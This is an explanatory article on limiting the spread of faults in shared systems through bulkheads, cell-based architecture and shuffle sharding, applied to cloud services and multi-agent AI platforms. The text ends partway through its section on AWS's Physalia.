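# Cells, bulkheads and shuffle sharding: limiting how far a fault spreads through shared systems and AI agents

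## How one fault reaches everyone who shares a system

Fault isolation means dividing a computer system so that a failure in one part leaves the others working. It matters most in cloud computing, where a provider serves many customers from the same machines. Sharing machines keeps the price down but lets a single failure reach every customer. Operators of AI agents face the same problem when many agents use the same tools and models.

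*Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, explains the danger with a service of eight workers, which may be servers, queues or databases. Any worker can handle any customer's request, so if one breaks down, the other seven absorb its work and the operator needs little spare capacity. Now suppose a customer sends a poison request, which makes any worker that processes it fail. The first worker crashes. The customer's software gets no answer and tries again, and a second worker crashes. After eight attempts no worker is left, and every customer has lost the service, including those who never sent anything unusual.

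Spare workers do not help here. They protect against chance failures, because a dead disk in one worker does not affect the others. But all the workers run the same code and so contain the same bug, and crashing eight more of them would take only eight more attempts. AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* points out that capping each customer's rate of requests does not help either. The request does harm because of what it contains, and eight copies of it would pass under any reasonable cap.

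A fault's blast radius is the share of users, agents or resources it can affect. In the eight-worker service, a poison request has a blast radius of 100%. Even a fault in a small component can have a large blast radius. On April 2, 2026, Microsoft 365 users in every major region lost essential services for a little over an hour. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet traffic, concluded that a failure's reach depends on what relies on the faulty component and hardly at all on where that component is.

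A tenant is one customer, team or group of agents among several that use the same system. Shared state is data or configuration that several users or agents read or change, so damage to it reaches all of them. Cloud engineers separate a service's data plane, which does the everyday work, from its control plane, which creates and configures resources. When a customer rents a virtual machine (a simulated computer on the provider's hardware), the control plane finds a physical server with room and sets the machine up. The running machine belongs to the data plane. Control planes are more complicated than data planes, which makes them statistically more likely to fail, according to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*. Van der Merwe (2026), in *On building scalable control planes*, compares the control plane to a thermostat because it keeps comparing what exists with what should exist and correcting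 the difference. The AWS team behind the virtual machines had a rule that running machines must keep running whatever happens to the control plane. Under that rule, a control-plane outage stops customers from starting new machines but does not interrupt their existing work.

### Five kinds of fault

Faults spread by different routes, and a barrier across one route may leave another open. It therefore helps to distinguish five kinds of fault: overload, poison requests, bad changes, corrupted data, and components that an attacker has taken over.

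When one cluster of servers fails, its traffic can overload the cluster that takes over. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a cluster that handles 1,000 requests a second. When a second cluster fails, its traffic moves to the first, which now receives 1,200. The first cluster runs short of processor time or memory, its servers begin to crash, and it completes well under 1,000 requests a second. Retries multiply the load further. If three layers of software each make up to four attempts, one user action can turn into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. Recovery can require cutting the load far below what the service used to handle. In another of Google's examples, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second starts to collapse at 11,000. Cutting the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not save it, because by then only a few servers are up and each restarted one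 receives far more than its share. If a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

None of this requires an attacker. AWS's *Noisy Neighbor* uses that term for a user whose load worsens the service for others. *Shuffle Sharding*, part of the manual for the open-source monitoring system Cortex, warns that one tenant who exhausts the memory could affect all the others.

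Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, collapsed in this way on November 12, 2026, when a hidden defect made its gateway servers freeze under heavy load. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that coincided that day, each within normal limits: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams chat had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. As servers froze, automatic failover sent their traffic to the working ones, which exposed them to the same defect. More than 80% of the affected gateways eventually stopped responding, and Exchange traffic fell 84% within an hour, according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* (2026). Meanwhile, users' devices kept trying to connect at up to 68% above the expected rate, which threatened to overwhelm each server as it came back. The outage lasted almost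 18 hours, according to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), the traffic analysis behind those figures.

A poison request spreads its damage when it is repeated, as in the eight-worker service. Google's engineers call it a "Query of Death", and *On Sharding* (2019), an essay on ways of splitting work among servers, calls the worry "not rare at all". Servers that run AI models have the same weakness. In vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, a malformed workload from one client could crash the engine for all clients until someone restarted it, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*, an entry in a catalogue of security flaws. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22773* reports that in vLLM versions before 0.12.0, a single tiny image could shut down a server running one particular type of vision model.

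A bad change can spread without retries because the operator's own release system carries it to every machine. On November 18, 2025, a configuration file at Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for many other firms, doubled in size after a faulty database query. ThousandEyes recounts that the file then exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that routes traffic, which affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others. Cloudflare traced the trigger to a failed rollout of its bot-detection model. A change that goes everywhere at once easily becomes a common-cause fault, one that strikes several supposedly independent parts together. A bad change may also lie dormant before it causes trouble. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that the defect behind the Exchange outage came from an update that Microsoft had begun to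 roll out in July and that ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's laboratories had tested the update on less powerful hardware and with a different mix of traffic. Neither the update nor the overload that accompanied it would have done the damage alone.

Corrupted data spreads a fault when other programs read it. In October 2025, AWS's database service DynamoDB became unreachable in one region because of a single wrong record in DNS, the system that translates names into internet addresses. According to ThousandEyes, a delayed process overwrote a newer plan for the addresses with an older one just as a cleanup process deleted the older one, which left the record empty. Every program that looked up the service's public address in that region failed to connect, including AWS's own services, and systems that depended on the database then had further failures.

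When an attacker takes over a component, how far the damage spreads depends on which data and systems the component can access and which other components accept its output without checking it. A compromised program exposes every tenant it holds credentials for. AWS's *SaaS Tenant Isolation Strategies* treats any crossing from one tenant's resources to another's as an event a software business may never recover from. The attacker can also keep the component working normally so that nobody investigates it.

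### Components that stop and components that go wrong

A crashed server is comparatively easy to deal with. Monitoring software regularly checks each server's health, and traffic goes elsewhere if a server doesn't answer. (In the eight-worker service, this rerouting spreads the poison request, but the operator at least knows that something is wrong.) A component that keeps running but does the wrong thing passes the check. In February 2026, a cleanup job at Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It did more damage the longer it ran, withdrawing about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers reversed the change. The resulting outage lasted six hours, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

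Overload and poison requests mostly stop components. Corrupted data and takeovers often leave them running, and bad changes can do either.

For AI agents, faults that occur while the system is running matter more. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks of several steps on its own. A large language model, a system trained to produce text, decides what the agent does next. The agent also has tools, such as web search or a payment system, and usually some form of memory. User instructions, tool output and saved notes all reach the model as text, and the agent acts on that text. A conventional program that expects a number and receives an error page will usually halt, but a language model can treat the error page as ordinary input and continue.

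Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents such a case in a personal-assistant system in daily use. A logging bug put an error page into a cache. The downstream model turned the page into a confident industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system delivered the analysis to its user as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". The study covers 22 incidents over about eight weeks. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing during most of them. Wu collected only incidents that had a silent phase, from one system with one operator, so the study cannot show how common such failures are.

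Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, ran 12 multi-agent systems and found that about 75% of the failures were silent, meaning that the system returned a plausible but unusable answer. The rest were explicit, such as a crash, a timeout or an empty reply. The models included small ones from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini, and the proportion may well differ for current ones. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted silent failures among all runs, not just failed ones, and confirmed 170 in 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks, on tasks where work could pass its tests and still be insecure.

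An agent that makes a mistake but keeps running passes the mistake on, unlike one that stops. *Dittany* (2026), which proposes a way to repair failed runs of multi-agent systems, describes how later agents may reuse an unsupported result in their prompts, tool inputs or the final answer. A health check does not catch the error at any of these steps.

### What AI agents share

Agents that belong to different tenants may share a tool server, a registry, a memory store and a model endpoint even if they never exchange messages. A tool server gives agents access to a tool or data source, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for these connections. A registry is a catalogue from which agents or their operators find and install tools, skills or other agents. A memory store is a database where agents save text or records and retrieve them in later tasks. A model endpoint is the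 network address at which a provider serves an AI model to many users.

For example, an online shop's agent might receive a complaint about a late parcel. The agent searches a registry for a tool that can track this carrier's parcels. It sends the parcel number to the tool server listed there and learns that customs is holding the parcel. It then retrieves a note from a memory store, where another agent recorded a month ago that this customer prefers refunds to replacements. At every step, the agent sends the text gathered so far to a model endpoint, and the model's answer determines the next step. The agent finally issues a refund.

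Each of the four could bring a fault into this task and into the work of many other agents. A false entry in the registry would direct every agent that needs this carrier to the wrong server. An attacker who controlled the tracking server could influence what all its users' agents read. The note about refunds might be wrong or belong to a different customer, and every agent that retrieved it would receive the same error. If the endpoint is overloaded, the shop's agent stops along with everyone else's. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* names computing power, memory, programming interfaces and language models as the shared parts where one tenant's heavy use is most likely to slow the others. Endpoint outages are already familiar. Haranas lists those of Anthropic's Claude in August and of Google's Gemini among the ten biggest cloud outages of 2026.

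Cloud providers limit the spread of such faults in three main ways. A bulkhead, named after the walls between a ship's watertight compartments, is a fixed limit that stops one kind of work from using up resources that other work needs. A cell is a complete, independent copy of a service that handles a fixed subset of tenants and shares no state with other copies. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* gives the example of a service with ten cells, where the failure of one leaves 90% of requests unaffected. Shuffle sharding gives each tenant a small set of servers that may partly overlap other tenants' sets. If one tenant's requests crash its whole set, they will rarely take down all of another tenant's servers.

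## Bulkheads: reserving threads, connections and quotas

In *Release It!* (2007), the software engineer Michael Nygard applied the idea of a ship's bulkhead to software design. O'Reilly's *Bulkheads*, an extract from the book, describes separate servers as the most common form, since a hardware failure in one of four servers cannot affect the other three. A poison request can still crash all four if they serve the same customers. Engineers have since applied the idea to smaller resources, such as connections and quotas.

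Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* describes the division from both ends of a call. On the service's side, the operator splits the servers into groups and gives each client, or each class of clients, its own group. A client that sends too many requests then overwhelms only that group. On the caller's side, a program that uses several services keeps a separate pool of connections for each. If one service stops answering, it ties up its own pool while calls to the others continue. (Microsoft and AWS also apply the word "bulkhead" to complete copies of a service, more precisely known as cells.)

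The caller needs this protection because a slow service can do more harm than a dead one. A dead service usually refuses the connection at once, and the caller moves on. When a service is slow, each waiting call holds a connection, some memory and often a thread, which is a single line of work inside a program. *Application Resilience Engineering and Operations at Netflix with Hystrix* (Christensen, 2013) describes an incident from before Netflix had such limits. The typical response time of one internal system rose from under 100 milliseconds to over 1,000. Waiting calls used up the available resources, and the web servers turned away more than 80% of all requests.

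### How a call gets through or gets refused

Netflix built its bulkheads into Hystrix, a Java library that it released in late 2012. The system that answered requests from viewers' devices relied on dozens of internal services, and Hystrix wrapped the calls to each of them separately. In the basic arrangement, each service has its own small pool of threads, and Hystrix runs each call on a free thread from that service's pool. If all the threads are busy, the call can wait in a short queue. If the queue is also full, Hystrix refuses the call immediately.

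The program then returns an error or a substitute answer. One of Christensen's examples fetches a personalised list of films. If that fails, it tries a general list from a remote cache, and if that fails too, it uses a copy stored on the same machine. Hystrix also has a circuit breaker, which stops calls to a service for a while after too many have failed, giving the service time to recover.

Christensen recommends a queue of no more than five to ten places, and would rather enlarge the pool than the queue. While a call waits in the queue, the user request that made it still occupies a thread. With a queue of 100, one slow service could leave a hundred user requests waiting.

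### Sizing the pool

Little's law, from queueing theory, is L = λW, where L is the average number of calls in progress, λ is the average number that arrive each second, and W is the average number of seconds each one takes (Brooker, 2018, *Telling Stories About Little's Law*).

Suppose an agent platform can have 200 calls in progress at once, across all its tools. Its agents call a search tool 20 times a second, and each call takes half a second, so the search tool needs 20 × 0.5 = 10 of the 200 slots. If the search provider slows down and each call takes 30 seconds, the same traffic would need 20 × 30 = 600 slots. Since none of the slow calls finishes in the first 30 seconds, they pile up at 20 a second and fill the pool in about 10 seconds. From then on, an agent that only needs to read a file has to wait, even though the file tool is working normally.

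With a limit of 20 slots for search, search calls fill their allowance in about a second and the platform refuses the rest. Each call holds its slot for 30 seconds, so search completes only one call every 1.5 seconds. The other tools keep 180 slots, so the bulkhead protects their users but not those who need search. A timeout can free search slots sooner if the platform can actually cancel an overdue call. Cancelling after one second would free slots fast enough to try every search, but a provider that needs 30 seconds per search would still return nothing.

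The limit of 20 is twice the normal need, which leaves room for the traffic or the duration to double. Christensen gives a similar example in which 30 requests a second at 0.2 seconds each need six threads, and a few spare threads bring the pool to ten. According to a comment in the Hystrix source code, the pool should be large enough for healthy traffic but small enough to hold back slow calls.

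Little's law uses long-run averages, so it gives a starting point. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, notes that traffic spikes, partly because people schedule automatic jobs for midnight or the top of the hour. The quantities in the law also affect one another. Calls take longer when many are in progress, and callers who give up may try again, which raises the arrival rate when the system is already slow. Netflix (2012) therefore set its limits from observation. Engineers released each new pool with generous settings, usually ten threads and a one-second timeout, ran it on all servers for 24 hours, and then lowered the settings as far as the measured traffic allowed.

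### Threads, counters, processes and quotas

A thread pool adds a small delay, because the program has to hand each call to another thread and wait for the result. Christensen measured this delay on Netflix's production servers, for a service that each server called about 60 times a second. The typical call had no added delay, but one in ten took at least 3 milliseconds longer, and one in a hundred at least 9 milliseconds longer. In return, the calling thread can stop waiting when a call takes too long.

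A semaphore, which has less overhead than a thread pool, is a counter that goes up when a call starts and down when it ends. The program refuses new calls while the counter is at its limit. The call runs on the caller's own thread, so the caller cannot abandon it, a restriction InfoQ (2012) noted when Hystrix came out. Netflix used semaphores for very fast in-memory lookups, at around 5,000 a second per server, and thread pools for code from other teams that it did not fully trust.

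Threads and semaphores both leave the work inside one process, where a crash stops all of it. The operating system keeps separate processes apart, so a crash in one does not stop the others. *ToolRegistry* (2025) describes a library for managing agents' tools that offers separate processes for tools that use the network and threads for quick local ones. The library switches to threads automatically if it cannot package a tool's data for another process, so a tool can lose its isolation without anyone deciding that it should.

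Containers go further by giving each program its own share of processor time and memory. Microsoft's sample configuration reserves a quarter of a processor for a service and caps it at one processor. *CPU-Limits kill Performance* (2025) disputes the need for such caps, arguing that the reservation already provides most of the protection neighbouring programs need, while a cap restricts useful work and runaway bugs alike.

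Cloud services also use quotas as bulkheads. In AWS's Lambda service, which runs customers' functions on demand, a customer can reserve part of the account's capacity for one function. The reservation guarantees the function that capacity and also caps its use at that amount. AWS's *Configuring reserved concurrency for an Event Function* gives the example of an account with 1,000 units that reserves 100 for one function. All other functions share the remaining 900 and can't use the reserved units even when they are idle, so splitting a shared pool can leave capacity unused.

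Many quotas limit how many requests a tenant may send per second or minute, regardless of how long each request takes. Such a limit would not have protected the agent platform, because the search calls filled 200 slots without ever exceeding 20 a second. AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP02 Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling*, part of its advice on running agents, warns that tenants can use long-running operations to get around a limit applied where requests enter. It recommends separate limits for requests, model calls, memory and tools.

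### When the refused caller is an agent

A failed call does more harm to an agent in the middle of a task than to a web page, which can leave out a list of recommendations. According to *HiveMind* (2026), a single coding agent session may make dozens of model calls, each dependent on the previous answer, and consume 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. If one call fails, the agent typically cannot recover, because it has already changed files and a restart discards the context it had built up.

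An agent platform may therefore do better to refuse new tasks than to refuse calls within tasks it has already accepted. Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* gives the same advice for Amazon's services. If customers need one call to start a job and another to finish it, the service should favour the finishing calls, because otherwise it fills up with jobs that nobody can complete.

Longer queues may also suit agents better than they suited Netflix. *ToolSched* (2026), a proposal for scheduling the tool calls of agents that share a machine, observes that a language model is hardly affected by when a tool's result arrives. OpenAI's interface, for instance, sets no deadline for returning one. A background agent could wait a minute for a slot, while a Netflix viewer would not. A person waiting for an agent's answer will still notice the delay, and a waiting agent still takes up memory.

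A limit can also apply to each task, so that no single agent takes too much. In its experiments on resource-exhaustion attacks, *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) allowed each task at most 100 model calls and 400 tool calls, and stopped any tool after 120 seconds.

### What replaced Hystrix

By late 2012, Netflix was running more than 10 billion calls a day through more than 40 thread pools, and more than 200 billion a day through semaphores. In one production test of these limits, engineers deliberately added more than a second of delay to a service that normally answered in about 15 to 20 milliseconds. Hystrix returned up to about 5,000 substitute answers a second, while about one request a second ended in an error. Netflix reported these figures from measurements on its own servers, so they do not show what viewers saw.

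Netflix later stopped developing Hystrix and kept it only for existing applications. For new projects it turned to resilience4j, an open-source library with the same two kinds of bulkhead. According to Resilience4j's *Bulkhead*, the semaphore version by default allows 25 calls at once and rejects any more immediately. The thread-pool version has a default queue of 100, far longer than Christensen advised.

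Limits of this kind are now built into Spring, a widely used framework for Java applications. Since version 7.0, programmers can limit simultaneous calls with one line of code, as Spring's *Resilience Features* documents. *Core Spring Resilience Features* (Brannen, 2025) explains that this is particularly useful with virtual threads. These use so few resources that programs usually don't limit their number, which removes the accidental bulkhead that a fixed pool provided by capping the number of threads.

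Netflix also shifted its effort from fixed settings to limits that adjust automatically to a system's current performance. Uber did the same, and its *Cinnamon Auto-Tuner* (2023) adapts an algorithm that computers use to avoid congesting a network.

### Where bulkheads fail

Self-adjusting limits became attractive because fixed ones are hard to set well. Yanacek recalls Amazon trying to find a good default for the number of connections a server should accept. When the limit was too low, servers turned customers away despite having plenty of capacity, and when it was too high, they became slow and unresponsive. Even a good limit became unsuitable once the workload changed. Self-adjusting limits also rely on an estimate of capacity, and Uber warns that if the estimate is too low, a service rejects requests it could have handled.

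The pattern of refused requests helps an operator tell a bad limit from a failing service. ExternalService's *Concurrency Limiting*, the manual for another such library, suggests that a steady trickle of refusals usually means the limit is too low, and a sudden spike means the other service is slowing down. Raising the limit is the wrong response to a spike, though Netflix's engineers often did so in the early days. The company's guide gives the example of 100 servers that may each open ten connections to a service. When the service slows, all 1,000 connections fill up, and doubling the limit puts 2,000 connections on a service that is already struggling.

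Limits can also be too high in total. If ten tools share 200 slots and each may use 40, any five slow tools can fill the pool. Tools often depend on the same system, which makes them more likely to slow down together. In one incident at Netflix, a single slow system caused trouble in six of the wrapped calls to three different systems.

Counting calls works poorly when some use far more resources than others. *Enhancing OLAP Resilience at LinkedIn* (2026) reports this problem in a shared analytics database, where one query may take microseconds and another several seconds, yet each counts as one. LinkedIn's engineers responded by budgeting each workload's processor time and memory and adding a mechanism that stops runaway queries.

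Workloads separated by a bulkhead can also still share the layers beneath it. Containers on one machine share the kernel, the core of the operating system, which uses locks to make programs take turns with the same internal records. In *Locked In, Leaked Out*, Anjali (2025) measured how often separate workloads competed for the same locks. The most common sources of interference were the file system's journal and the kernel's memory allocator. Agents can similarly share a model endpoint. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* recommends separate runtime environments for user-facing and background agents, but notes that all agents in an account draw on one quota of model capacity. Unless the operator divides that quota too, a background job that exhausts it also stops the user-facing agents.

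Bulkheads don't stop corrupted data. A search tool that returns false results in half a second uses the same ten slots as one that returns true results, so it doesn't trigger any limit. Christensen acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that the protection "only moves the problem" if a program survives a network failure but then receives an answer that breaks it elsewhere. In another of Netflix's tests, the bulkhead worked and supplied substitute answers, but a bug in handling those answers caused a 99% error rate in one part of the system.

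Substitute answers carry a particular risk for agents. Hystrix let programmers return an empty list when a service was unavailable. On a web page, this only hides a feature, but a language model that gets an empty list from a search tool may conclude that there was nothing to find. The bulkhead would then have turned an overload that monitoring can detect into false information in the agent's context. An explicit error message is safer, although Wu's case of the invented platform crisis shows that a model can misread errors too.

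## Cells: complete copies that share nothing but a router

A bulkhead divides one resource, such as threads or connections, and leaves the rest of the service shared, while a cell divides nearly everything. If an application consists of a load balancer, some servers and a database, each cell has its own set of all three and serves a fixed group of customers. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023), which draws on more than ten years of the company's practice, says that cells should not call one another or share storage. Corrupted data in one cell's database then affects only that cell's customers, whereas limiting threads would not contain the corruption.

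Microsoft's *Deployment Stamps pattern* describes the same idea. Microsoft calls each copy a stamp and uses stamps in several of its own cloud services, including Azure Storage. Each user belongs to one stamp, so if a New Yorker whose data is in an East Coast stamp travels to California, their requests still go to the East Coast.

Dividing an application into cells doesn't always require more machines. In one AWS example, an application keeps its 30 servers and groups them into cells. But AWS also lists high infrastructure cost as a disadvantage of cells, and Microsoft expects costs to rise substantially, partly because separate copies can't share spare capacity.

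### The path of a request

Suppose a company runs a platform for AI agents and divides it into ten cells. To start a task, a program belonging to customer 4023 sends a request to the single address that all customers use, where the cell router receives it. The router reads the customer number, which serves as the partition key, finds that the customer belongs to cell 3, and forwards the request. The servers in cell 3 run the task and save the result in that cell's database.

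The router only sends each request to the right cell. AWS wants it to be the "thinnest possible layer", without any business logic, because all cells depend on it and its failure would affect every customer.

A separate control plane creates cells, assigns new customers to them and publishes the assignments. In one of AWS's designs, the router loads the assignments into memory, so it can keep forwarding requests while the control plane is down. Another design gives each customer its own web address, which DNS resolves to the right cell, so requests don't pass through a routing program.

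A good partition key appears in almost every request and divides the work so that few requests need more than one cell. The customer number suits the agent platform if each customer's agents use only that customer's data. It would suit a social network badly, because users constantly read what others have written. Some operations will need several cells under any key. Microsoft gives the example of counting all of a company's customers, which requires querying every stamp and adding up the results. AWS suggests sending calls between cells back through the router, so that the cells need no direct connections.

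### What happens when an eleventh cell joins

The router needs a rule for finding a customer's cell. The common rules all work well while the number of cells stays the same. They differ most when the operator adds an eleventh cell to the existing ten, because some rules reassign more customers than others, and reassigning a customer means moving its data.

The most flexible rule is a table with one entry for each customer. When the operator adds a cell, no existing customer has to move. The operator can fill the cell with new customers or relocate a few existing ones. But the router then depends on a large table that must always be available and up to date. If a new entry takes a minute to reach the router, a customer who sends a request right after signing up has no cell.

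A table of ranges is smaller. Customers 1 to 50,000 might belong to cell 1 and the next 50,000 to cell 2. A new cell can take the next range or half of an existing one. But the operator has less control, and several busy customers may fall into the same range.

The modulo rule needs no table. A hash function turns the customer number into a large, random-looking number. The router divides this by the number of cells, and the remainder gives the cell. Adding a cell changes the divisor. A customer whose hash is 23 has a remainder of 3 with ten cells but 1 with eleven. Only one customer in eleven keeps the same remainder, so about 91% of customers have to move, although moving about 9% would give the new cell an equal share.

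Consistent hashing avoids most of these moves. In the best-known version, cells and customers both have positions on a ring, and each customer belongs to the next cell along. A new cell takes over only the customers between itself and the cell before it. But if each cell has only one position, the gaps between cells are uneven, so some cells get more customers than others. A new cell also takes customers from only one neighbour. Similarly, if a server on such a ring fails, the next one takes over all its data. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to place each server at many points on the ring so that several others share a failed server's data. The router then has to store more positions.

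Later algorithms use less memory, but some have restrictions. *Local Rendezvous Hashing* (2025) notes that jump hashing, for example, works only with buckets numbered in sequence. An operator who uses it can add or remove a cell at the end of the sequence but cannot remove cell 4 of ten.

AWS describes a common compromise that uses a fixed number of logical buckets, typically tens of thousands. The modulo rule assigns each customer to a bucket, and a table assigns each bucket to a cell. Since the number of buckets never changes, each customer stays in the same bucket. With 20,000 buckets and ten cells, each cell holds 2,000. An eleventh cell needs about 1,818 buckets for an equal share, or roughly 182 from each existing cell, and the operator can move them one at a time.

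| Rule | What the router stores | Customers who move when an eleventh cell joins ten |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | One entry per customer | Only those the operator chooses |
| Ranges | One entry per range | Those in the part of a range that changes cells |
| Modulo | The number of cells | About 91% |
| Consistent hashing on a ring | The positions of each cell | About 9% on average |
| Fixed buckets | One entry per bucket | About 9% for an equal share |

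Hashing gives each cell about the same number of customers, but some customers send far more requests than others. AWS therefore recommends an override table that assigns particular customers to particular cells, regardless of the general rule (a full table already allows this). The operator can use it to give a very busy customer more room, to run tests, or to quarantine a customer. For example, if one customer's requests keep crashing servers, the operator can move that customer to a cell where it harms nobody else.

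### The size of a cell

With a hundred equal cells instead of ten, the failure of one affects only 1% of customers. Small cells are also easier to test. The operator of a very large service can rarely simulate its full load, but can push a single cell past its breaking point and learn how much it can safely handle. If every cell rejects traffic above that level, the service can grow by adding cells of a size the operator has already tested.

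Large systems can run into limits that do not appear at a smaller scale. At the online games company Roblox (2026), the busiest user of one cache went from 10 million to over 100 million requests a second within three months. A single cache cluster could not grow enough to handle that load, because coordinating its servers makes a very large cluster unstable. Roblox limits each cluster to 400 nodes and puts a proxy in front of several clusters, so that its applications can use them as one cache.

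However, a cell has to be big enough for the largest customer. Larger cells also use hardware more efficiently and leave the operator with fewer copies to update and monitor. AWS leaves the choice of size to operators, but advises them to work out how many transactions, tenants and gigabytes a cell can support, and what each cell will cost.

A customer may still outgrow its cell. In AWS's example, a cell handles 10,000 transactions a second and one customer starts to send more. The operator can give that customer its own cell, and AWS says a surprising number of customers are willing to pay for one. If a whole cell is still too small, the operator has to add a second part to the partition key. The agent platform could combine the customer number with a project number, which would let one customer's projects run in different cells. Requests about all the customer's projects would then have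 to collect data from several cells.

### Moving a customer in four steps

As customers grow and cells fill up, the operator occasionally has to move a customer and its data to another cell. AWS divides the move into four steps.

1. Copy the data to the new cell, while the old cell's version remains the authoritative one.
2. Make the new copy authoritative.
3. Redirect requests from the old cell to the new one.
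4. Delete the data from the old cell.

This order keeps exactly one version authoritative at any time. If two cells accepted changes for customer 4023 at once, one agent could record a refund in one cell while another agent, reading from the other cell, issued the refund again. Copying takes time, so any changes the customer makes during the first step must also reach the new cell before the second step. The redirect is necessary because some routers may still have the old assignment in memory.

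While the redirect lasts, the customer depends on two cells. AWS also suggests having the control plane coordinate the switch with the router, which minimizes such dependencies. Microsoft warns that moving tenants can be difficult because the application needs its own code to export one tenant's data and then remove it. AWS advises building the mechanism for moving tenants at the start, since the first choice of cell size may be wrong. Both companies recommend running at least two cells from the beginning. Microsoft explains that with only one, programmers easily write code that assumes there will never be another.

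### Does dividing a service make it more available?

Suppose an undivided service fails twice a year for three hours each time, so every customer loses six hours a year. The operator then divides it into ten cells, and each cell fails as often and for as long as the whole service did. There are now 20 failures a year, each affecting a tenth of the customers, and the average customer still loses six hours. In general, n cells have n times as many failures, each affecting 1/n of the customers, so the average downtime per customer stays the same.

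AWS accepts this arithmetic but still expects availability to improve. It expects cells to fail less often because engineers have tested them at their maximum size, and to recover faster because there are fewer servers to examine when something breaks. Both reasons are plausible, but the guide gives no measurements to support them. If the average failure lasted two hours instead of three, each customer would lose four hours a year.

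Whether cells make failures rarer for each customer depends on the cause. Some defects, such as one that freezes a server after a month of running, may hit every cell as often as they hit the undivided service. But a poison request comes from one customer, so it affects only that customer's cell. If customers send ten such requests a year between them, everyone using an undivided service suffers ten outages. With ten cells there are still ten outages, but the average customer suffers only one. The harm from a bad update can also be limited to one cell if the operator installs it there first and withdraws it when that cell fails.

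Even if average downtime stays the same, everyone will lose service at once much less often. In the example, each cell is down for six of the 8,760 hours in a year. If cells fail independently, any two are down at the same time for about 15 seconds a year on average, and all ten are almost never down together. Real cells are not fully independent, since one fault can hit several at once. The operator's engineers also have more incidents to deal with. There are nearly 60 hours a year when at least one cell is down, compared with six hours of downtime for the undivided service.

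AWS asks, without answering, whether it is better for all customers to have 5% of their requests fail or for 5% of customers to have all their requests fail. The number of failed requests may be the same in both cases, but the effect on users can be very different.

Some agent tasks need 50 successful model calls in a row. If every call has a 5% chance of failing and nothing retries it, only about 8% of each customer's tasks finish (0.95^50). If the same failures are confined to one cell with 5% of the customers, the other 95% of customers finish all their tasks. But if the failures are random and the platform tries each call up to three times, more than 99% of tasks finish, and spreading the failures over everyone is better. If overload causes the failures, however, retries add to the overload.

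### Cells are not meant for failover

The purpose of cells is to contain overload and bad updates. AWS states that it did not design them as failover domains, and it advises against relying on sending a failed cell's customers to a healthy one. An overloaded cell's traffic could overload the next cell too, and the next cell would not normally have the customers' data.

An availability zone is one of the groups of data centres that a cloud provider keeps separate within a region. If an operator spreads its cells over three zones and places each cell entirely within one, losing a zone takes a third of the customers offline. The operator can accept this or keep a replica of each cell in another zone, but replicas are expensive, and continuous copying between cells weakens their separation. Alternatively, each cell can span several zones, so that it survives the loss of one without relying on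 another cell. AWS considers this the better choice for most services, though it makes a partly broken zone harder to avoid.

### Physalia: millions of small databases

Cells are simplest for services that store little data. Physalia, a database that AWS began to build in 2013, applies them to data that must be correct and current for every customer. It supports Elastic Block Store (EBS), which provides disks, or "volumes", to virtual machines over the network. EBS keeps each volume on two servers, a primary and a replica. If the two lose contact, only one copy can be treated as valid, because two servers accepting different changes would corrupt the volume. Physalia stores the decision about which copy is valid.

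An outage on April 21, 2011, showed why they needed a system of their own. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011), engineers upgrading the network in one availability zone mistakenly directed traffic onto a backup network that could not carry it. Many storage servers lost contact with one another, and each treated the servers holding its second copies as failed. When the network recovered, they all searched for space to make new copies, and they kept searching after the free space soon ran out. Because EBS blocks access to a volume until it has a new valid copy, about 13% of the zone's volumes became stuck.

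The fault then spread beyond the zone through the EBS control plane, which served the whole region. Requests to create volumes in the affected zone got no answer and had a long timeout, so they filled the control plane's only thread pool. Customers in healthy zones could no longer create volumes either. Engineers ended this part of the outage by refusing requests to create volumes in the affected zone. A separate bulkhead for each zone would have kept the other zones working.

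A few hours later the control plane failed again. It also had to decide which copy of each volume was valid, and a software bug was crashing more and more storage servers, which added to the number of these decisions. Engineers had to disconnect the failing cluster from the control plane to protect the rest of the region. They took several days to restore the volumes, and they never recovered 0.07% of the zone's volumes in a consistent state.

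EBS therefore needs these decisions most urgently when much of the data centre is already broken. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes how Physalia replaced the one shared database with a separate cell for each volume. The volume's identifier is the partition key, and cells never coordinate.

#### Why each cell has seven nodes

A Physalia cell keeps its data on seven nodes, each on a different server. At least four must agree on every change, so the cell keeps working if three nodes fail, and a minority cut off from the others cannot make conflicting changes.

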